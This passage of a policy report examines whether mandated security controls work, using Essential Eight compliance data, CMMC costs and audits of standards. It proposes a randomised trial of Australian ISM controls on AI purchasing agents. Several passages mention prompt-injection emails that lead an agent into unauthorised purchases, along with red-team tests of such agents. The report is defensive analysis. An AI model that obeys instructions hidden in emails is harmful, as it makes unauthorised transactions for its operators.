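### Large suppliers with alternatives

Only a few companies build the most capable models, and they have many other customers. If the department's terms were too demanding, one of these companies could decline the work, or offer its standard terms and wait. It could also invoke the cost test in section 1513, since losing a leading model is a cost to the department. There is little public evidence of a large AI company refusing security terms in particular, so this is mostly a prediction about bargaining.

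The Defense Department has bargaining power too. Its portfolio for AI and autonomy in fiscal 2026 was $13.4 billion, according to Lugo and Davis. Much of that is for drones and other autonomous vehicles, so the figure overstates the department's leverage over companies that sell language models. Suppliers may also have other reasons to meet defence terms. Companies that invested early in meeting past defence requirements gained a competitive edge, according to Freshfields. Crowell & Moring expects the new framework to help set standards well beyond defence, which would let a supplier spread the cost of compliance over more customers.

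A smaller buyer can strengthen its bargaining position by making it easier to switch suppliers. ISM-1788 recommends identifying several possible suppliers for critical products and services, and ISM-1574 recommends that providers store data so that the customer can move it without loss. If the Australian department could switch the purchasing agent to another model in a fortnight, it could refuse bad terms. However, it would have to test the agent again after the switch, which makes its threat to leave less convincing.

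### Small suppliers who leave

The strongest evidence against demanding terms is their cost to small contractors. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), the US Small Business Administration estimates that CMMC can cost a small firm about $593,800 per certification with an outside assessment, and about $388,600 where self-assessment is enough. The agency also claims that the burden has caused many small contractors to leave defence work or consider leaving. However, the agency represents small firms' interests within the government, and its estimates are of what the cost "can reach" rather than what a typical firm pays.

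The two estimates differ by about $205,000, roughly a third of the higher one. They cover different groups of firms, so the difference isn't simply the assessor's fee. Still, the estimates suggest that most of the cost comes from meeting and documenting the requirements, which the July suspension left in place, so the suspension may help small firms less than its supporters hope.

A shortage of assessors made outside assessment more expensive. There were only around 100 in May 2026, and experts quoted in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) thought the department needed thousands. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), an association of federal contractors, supported the pause and blamed the shortage for driving up prices. The shortage is a stronger argument for training more assessors or phasing in assessments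 more slowly than it is against outside assessment itself. Adding AI to the assessments would make the shortage worse.

Losing small suppliers can also harm security, since the department then depends on fewer companies and has less choice when one of them performs badly. Keeping a supplier that can't protect the aircraft drawings is also a risk. Section 1513 allows the department to address both risks by tying requirements to what each contractor does. A five-person firm that writes the purchasing agent's instructions, and never holds the model or the drawings, could be required only to protect its accounts, have someone review every change to the instructions, and report any break-in. The company that hosts the model and stores the drawings would have many more duties and an outside assessor.

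## Whether compulsory controls improve security

Compulsory controls justify their cost to departments and suppliers only if they prevent harm. To do so, a mandate has to get more organisations to put the controls in place, and the controls have to stop attacks or limit the damage. A mandate can meet either condition without meeting the other.

Almost no evidence on either point comes from AI security. Most of the ISM's AI controls are a year old or less, and the Australian government has apparently published no figures on how many departments meet them. Compulsory controls have a much longer record in ordinary cyber security.

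### How many Australian entities comply

Since 1 July 2022 the PSPF has required departments to reach Maturity Level 2 on the Essential Eight. The levels run from 0 to 3, and an entity's overall level is that of its weakest strategy. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) surveys government entities every year. ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025), its latest report to parliament, gives the share of entities at Level 2 or higher:

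| Strategy | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight together | 25% | 15% | 22% |
| Multi-factor authentication | 54% | 23% | 34% |
| Restricting administrative privileges | 40% | 31% | 46% |
| Allowing only approved programs to run | 57% | 36% | 48% |
| Hardening user applications | 48% | 37% | 49% |
| Patching applications | 44% | 45% | 56% |
| Patching operating systems | 46% | 51% | 62% |
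| Regular backups | 70% | 59% | 67% |
| Restricting Microsoft Office macros | 64% | 68% | 81% |

The fall in 2023–24 doesn't mean that departments became less secure, because the directorate raised the standard for Level 2 in November 2023. Some entities had been using security questions as a second proof of identity, and the new version required a method that resists phishing. The mix of respondents also changed, as the share of entities that answered rose from 87% in 2023 (ASD, *Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture November 2023*, 2023) to 94% in 2025.

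The 22% also combines entities that must reach Level 2 with others that need not. Of the 180 entities that responded in 2025, 101 were non-corporate entities, which the PSPF binds, and 79 were corporate entities and government companies. About 40 of the 180 reached the required level. Even if all 40 were non-corporate, about 60% of the entities bound by the requirement hadn't met it three years after it began. The true share may be higher, because entities report their own results.

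The PSPF ratings look much better. ASD (2026) reports that 92% of entities were rated "Effective" overall and 79% for technology security. If those ratings cover the same 101 entities, at least about 40 were rated "Effective" for technology security without reaching the level the framework requires.

Auditors had found low compliance years earlier. In 2014 the Australian National Audit Office examined seven agencies against the four strategies that were then compulsory, and none fully complied. In 2017 it examined three large agencies, and one fully complied. A parliamentary committee then asked for the annual report that is now the source of the 22% figure.

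### What the mandate changed

These figures show that a mandate doesn't produce full compliance, but they can't show that it had no effect. The share might have been 10% without the mandate. The directorate could help show whether the mandate had an effect by publishing separate results for the entities the rule binds and those it doesn't.

One such comparison is possible for a much simpler duty, joining the directorate's partnership programme, which shares threat information and advice. The government made membership mandatory for non-corporate entities in July 2024, and by June 2025, 99% of them had joined. Membership was voluntary for another 92 entities, and the programme's total of 151 government members implies that only about 50 of these, or roughly 55%, had joined. The gap is large, though departments may have been keener to join in the first place.

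Joining a programme takes little effort, but replacing an old payroll system can take years. 59% of entities told ASD that legacy technology had impaired their work on the Essential Eight. They most often kept it because they lacked dedicated funding or a viable replacement, and a rule can't provide either.

Regular measurement may also help. The directorate scans government systems from the outside and sends each entity a quarterly report. In 2018 only 5% of government email domains had effective protection against forged senders, and by May 2025 about 85% did. But the same scans found effective encryption on only about a third of government web servers, so measurement isn't enough by itself.

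A compliance rate can be high simply because the control is easy to claim. In 2025, 70% of entities said they assessed supply chain risks, but some may have done no more than the two-page questionnaire that ISM-1452 allows.

### When outsiders check

Britain's experience suggests that self-reported figures are too generous. *Government cyber resilience* (National Audit Office, January 2025) reports that independent assessors examined 58 critical government IT systems and found significant gaps, including basic controls at a low level of maturity. Departments were running at least 228 legacy systems, and the government didn't know how vulnerable these were. One in three cyber security posts was vacant or filled by temporary staff.

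American defence contractors handling controlled unclassified information were contractually required to follow SP 800-171 by the end of 2017, but the Department of Defense largely relied on their own assurances that they complied. In July 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the contractors it examined did not consistently implement the required controls. The failings included missing multi-factor authentication, weak passwords and unfixed vulnerabilities. A later report from the same office drew on five audits between 2018 and 2023 and found that contracting officials had failed to verify compliance. The Pentagon introduced CMMC partly in response to these failures.

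Neither audit office compared the systems it audited with similar ones not under a mandate, and auditors often choose systems they expect to be important or weak. Still, the findings are consistent with the Australian ones. A mandate probably raises compliance most when the duty is easy to carry out and an outsider can see whether it has been done.

That is moderately good news for some AI controls. Giving the purchasing agent its own identity, or removing its permission to edit bank details, takes little work if the finance system already supports separate permissions. Preventing an email from overriding the agent's instructions is closer in difficulty to replacing the payroll system, and no remedy for it exists.

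### Whether compliance prevents harm

The British government often cites the finding that organisations with the controls in its Cyber Essentials scheme make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. If the certificate caused even half of that difference, it would be among the most cost-effective security measures.

Certified firms differ from others in ways that also affect insurance claims. A company that gets certified probably has a competent IT manager, who would have prevented some attacks anyway. Insurers may refuse to cover the weakest firms, which then never appear in the figures. Many small British firms also get free insurance with the certificate, and some may make few claims because they are small or have forgotten that they are covered. These are selection effects, meaning differences that existed before certification or that come from which firms end up in the data.

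In the Australian survey, entities that reached Level 2 on one strategy tended to reach it on the others. In 2024–25, 22% of entities reached Level 2 on all eight strategies. If results on the strategies were independent, the share would have been 0.7%, the product of the eight individual rates. A study that credits one control with preventing attacks may therefore be measuring the effect of good management.

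Studies of particular controls have the same difficulty, but the mechanism is at least clear. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023), Meyer and colleagues at Microsoft estimated that multifactor authentication cut the risk of account compromise by 99.2%, and by 98.6% when the password had already leaked. Microsoft sells multifactor authentication, but the mechanism is plausible because a thief with only a password lacks the second proof of identity.

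The effect of multi-factor authentication on a whole organisation looks much smaller. In 2023 Marsh McLennan, an insurance broker, compared clients' answers to security questionnaires with their claims. Organisations that used multi-factor authentication throughout were 1.4 times less likely to suffer a successful attack, a reduction of about 29%. Those that hardened their systems, for example by switching off unneeded functions, were nearly six times less likely to suffer one. The broker's clients aren't a random sample, and they reported their own practices. Both multi-factor results can be true, because an attacker who can't get into an account may find an unpatched server instead.

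Some of this evidence applies to AI. Multi-factor authentication protects the purchasing agent's administrator account just as it protects any other, and limiting the agent's permissions reduces damage as limiting an employee's does. But the insurance data don't measure how well filters or human approval would work against the hidden line about 400 laptops.

### Security flaws in the standards themselves

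An organisation can comply perfectly with a flawed standard. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) looked for such flaws in three American standards: the tax authority's rules for protecting tax information, the payment card industry's rules for card data, and a standard for security management on the electric grid. They assumed that an organisation followed every line and asked what could still go wrong.

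Six researchers, with an average of 14 years' experience, each read the tax rules separately and recorded every problem they found. They kept only the problems that all six accepted, then split up to audit the other two standards. They sorted the problems into four causes: rules that would directly expose sensitive data, rules that were impossible to enforce as written, missing steps that a secure result needs, and wording that allowed an insecure reading.

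The researchers found 148 problems across the three standards. Four outside experts, including a co-author of the electricity standard and a member of the card industry's standards council, checked 49 of them. They confirmed 36 from their own experience, thought 10 plausible and rejected three. This result is more convincing because the experts had some reason to defend the standards. But the researchers prioritized the most serious problems when choosing the 49, so the 73% confirmation rate may not apply to the other 99.

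Stevens and colleagues did not compare organisations that followed the standards with ones that didn't, and a standard with 50 gaps may still prevent many attacks. They conclude that auditing the standards themselves could make them more useful.

The same method would work on the ISM's AI controls. One problem to record would be that ISM-2113 doesn't specify who decides which actions are high-impact.

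Flaws in a standard can be harder to correct than to find. The researchers found no clear process for reporting a security problem in any of the three standards. By the time they published, their findings had led to one change, in the card industry's rules. The ISM is easier to correct because the directorate revises it every quarter.

### Objections to mandates

Critics of compulsory controls often argue that they replace judgement with box-ticking. All four experts in the American study had seen auditors use standards as line-by-line checklists, although NIST insists its guidelines were never meant for that. Stevens and colleagues also describe organisations that do the required work just before an audit and then neglect it until the next one. Others have rearranged their networks so that auditors examine fewer systems. A department could similarly draw the purchasing agent's boundary to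 exclude the language model.

Compulsory controls can make people check things they would otherwise ignore. People under audit do tend to follow the checklist instead of using their judgement, but often they would otherwise have done nothing. An officer who has never thought about an agent's permissions loses no judgement by having to check them. Compulsory controls do harm when the checklist grows so long that the security team has no time for anything else, which is a reason to keep the compulsory part short and leave the rest to the system's owner and authorising officer.

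Cost is a more serious problem for small suppliers. One organisation in the American study had 10% of its workforce working only on compliance. A large company can absorb that, but in a five-person firm it would take half of someone's time. The US Small Business Administration's estimates for CMMC also suggest that compliance is harder for small firms to absorb. Matching the duties to what each supplier handles would reduce the burden. Whether the remaining cost is justified depends on how much harm the controls prevent, and the evidence on that is too weak to decide.

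A passed assessment can also make people careless. Auditors certified the American retailer Target as compliant with the card industry's rules in September 2013, and attackers stole a large amount of customer data from it that November. This case proves little without a comparison of breach rates between certified retailers and similar uncertified ones. The Australian ratings are stronger evidence for the objection. There, 79% of entities were rated effective on technology security, although most had missed the required level on the Essential Eight. A minister who saw only the 79% figure would probably not guess that.

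Reporting assessment results in a form that is hard to misread is better than abolishing assessments, which would leave the minister knowing even less. A security chief can do more with "300 hostile emails tested on the March model, none succeeded; permissions not tested" than with a rating of "Effective", although the longer statement is less reassuring.

### Replacing the Essential Eight

The Essential Eight is a test case for the objection that fixed controls lag behind AI, because the Australian government is now replacing it. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) published the list in 2017, building on an earlier list of four. Chris Horlyck, ASD's head of cyber security resilience, concedes in iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years* that the list "started before cloud was really a big thing". Its controls were written for organisations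 that run their own computers, and they fit poorly when a cloud provider shares responsibility for security.

The directorate opened consultation on the replacement on 15 June 2026 (ASD, 2026) and launched it as the ASD Essentials four months later, on 15 October. The new framework has separate chapters for office IT, operational technology and cloud services. Each sets out the outcomes an organisation should achieve and the actions that lead to them. Organisations get a separate maturity rating for each area of their business, according to Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight with new cyber framework* (2026).

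The mandate takes longer to change than the text. ASD tells organisations to keep meeting their current obligations until regulators announce changes, and it will maintain both frameworks until then. Horlyck expected to start phasing out the Essential Eight in about a year and to retire it in about two, around mid-2028. The PSPF's 2026 release came out three months before the Essentials, so the earliest release that could require the new framework is the one due in July 2027, unless the Department of Home Affairs acts outside its annual cycle. The critical infrastructure rules also name the Essential Eight as an option and will need a separate amendment.

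The list failed the test on cloud computing. The directorate added some material on cloud services in 2023, but a chapter designed for organisations that work entirely in the cloud came nine years after the list. AI is now in a similar position. Horlyck said that AI agents might get their own chapter, because their identities and the threat of prompt injection differ so much from what conventional controls address. Instead, a separate paper on AI considerations accompanied the launch. The ISM's limits on what an AI agent may do are therefore less binding on departments than the duty to restrict Office macros.

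The delay matters less because, roughly speaking, a department can ignore the ISM's AI controls only if it explains why to an authorising officer. A short compulsory list can stay useful for longer if it is backed by a frequently updated catalogue. The arrangement is weakest where officials treat the short list as all they have to do.

Updating a mandated list too often causes a different problem. For years organisations complained that the directorate kept changing the requirements, and Horlyck told iTnews that they had a point. The directorate had been adding defences against new attacks to the existing maturity levels, so an agency could drop a level without becoming any less secure. The Essentials separates the controls from fixed maturity levels to avoid this. That may make results from 2028 even harder to compare with those from 2025, and parliament would lose its only long series of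 figures.

The new framework also depends more on assessors. Prins Ralston, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, said "whether your security actually works" is a better question than whether an organisation has ticked the box, but that someone has to answer it. His society publishes Information Age and certifies IT professionals, so it stands to gain from demand for qualified people, but he is right that assessors are scarce. Australia has just over 400 IRAP assessors, most of whom work for governments and large companies, and few of them can have much experience with AI agents.

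### A study that could answer the question for AI

The Australian government could test whether compulsory AI controls work by applying them first to a randomly chosen half of its entities. For example, it could make four of the ISM's controls on AI agents binding, covering permissions (ISM-2156 and ISM-2157), human approval (ISM-2113) and untrusted content (ISM-2158). The chosen half would have to comply in the first year and the rest in the second. Random selection would spread well-managed departments across both groups, which removes the main selection effect. The later group could still follow the controls voluntarily, so no entity would lose protection it would otherwise have had.

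Counting real incidents would not work, because they are too rare. The usual formula for the number of entities needed in each group is

*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares that suffer harm without and with the mandate. The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If 5% of entities had a serious AI incident each year and the mandate halved that, the study would need about 900 entities in each group. Australia had 102 non-corporate entities in June 2025.

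Incident counts would also be misleading. A department that starts logging its agent's actions will notice attacks it used to miss, so its recorded incidents may rise even as its security improves.

Simulated attacks avoid both problems. Outside testers who didn't know which group an entity was in could email attacks to a trial copy of its agent, adapting them as they went, and record whether the agent took a forbidden action. If they succeeded against half of the entities without the mandate and a fifth of those with it, 36 entities in each group would be enough to detect the difference.

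The testers should also inspect each system to see whether the controls are really in place. That would allow the study to separate the two claims about mandates. Suppose the mandate raised the share of entities with the controls from 30% to 70%, and successful attacks fell from 50% to 30%. Only 40% of entities changed their behaviour because of the mandate, so the controls' effect on those entities would be

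(50 − 30) / (70 − 30) = 0.5

or a fall of 50 percentage points in the chance of a successful attack. The calculation assumes that the mandate worked only through these controls. It would overstate their effect if the mandate also frightened departments into, say, hiring better staff.

If attacks barely fell even though most entities had complied, the controls would be at fault. If few had complied, the government would need to look at money, skills and enforcement before rewriting the controls.

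Shared products complicate the design. If five departments buy the same purchasing agent and one must limit the agent's permissions, the vendor may change the product for all five. The study should therefore assign whole products, not single departments, to each group, which reduces the number of independent comparisons. Some entities will also have no agent to test, so the government might need two or three years, or a partner such as Britain or Canada, to collect enough cases.

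The evaluation should also record the burdens the controls impose, including staff time, delayed projects and suppliers that withdrew. The directorate has some of the necessary skills, since it already simulates sophisticated attackers on the networks of a few high-priority organisations. But it also writes the controls, so another body, perhaps the Australian National Audit Office, should choose the measures in advance and publish the results whether or not they favour the controls.
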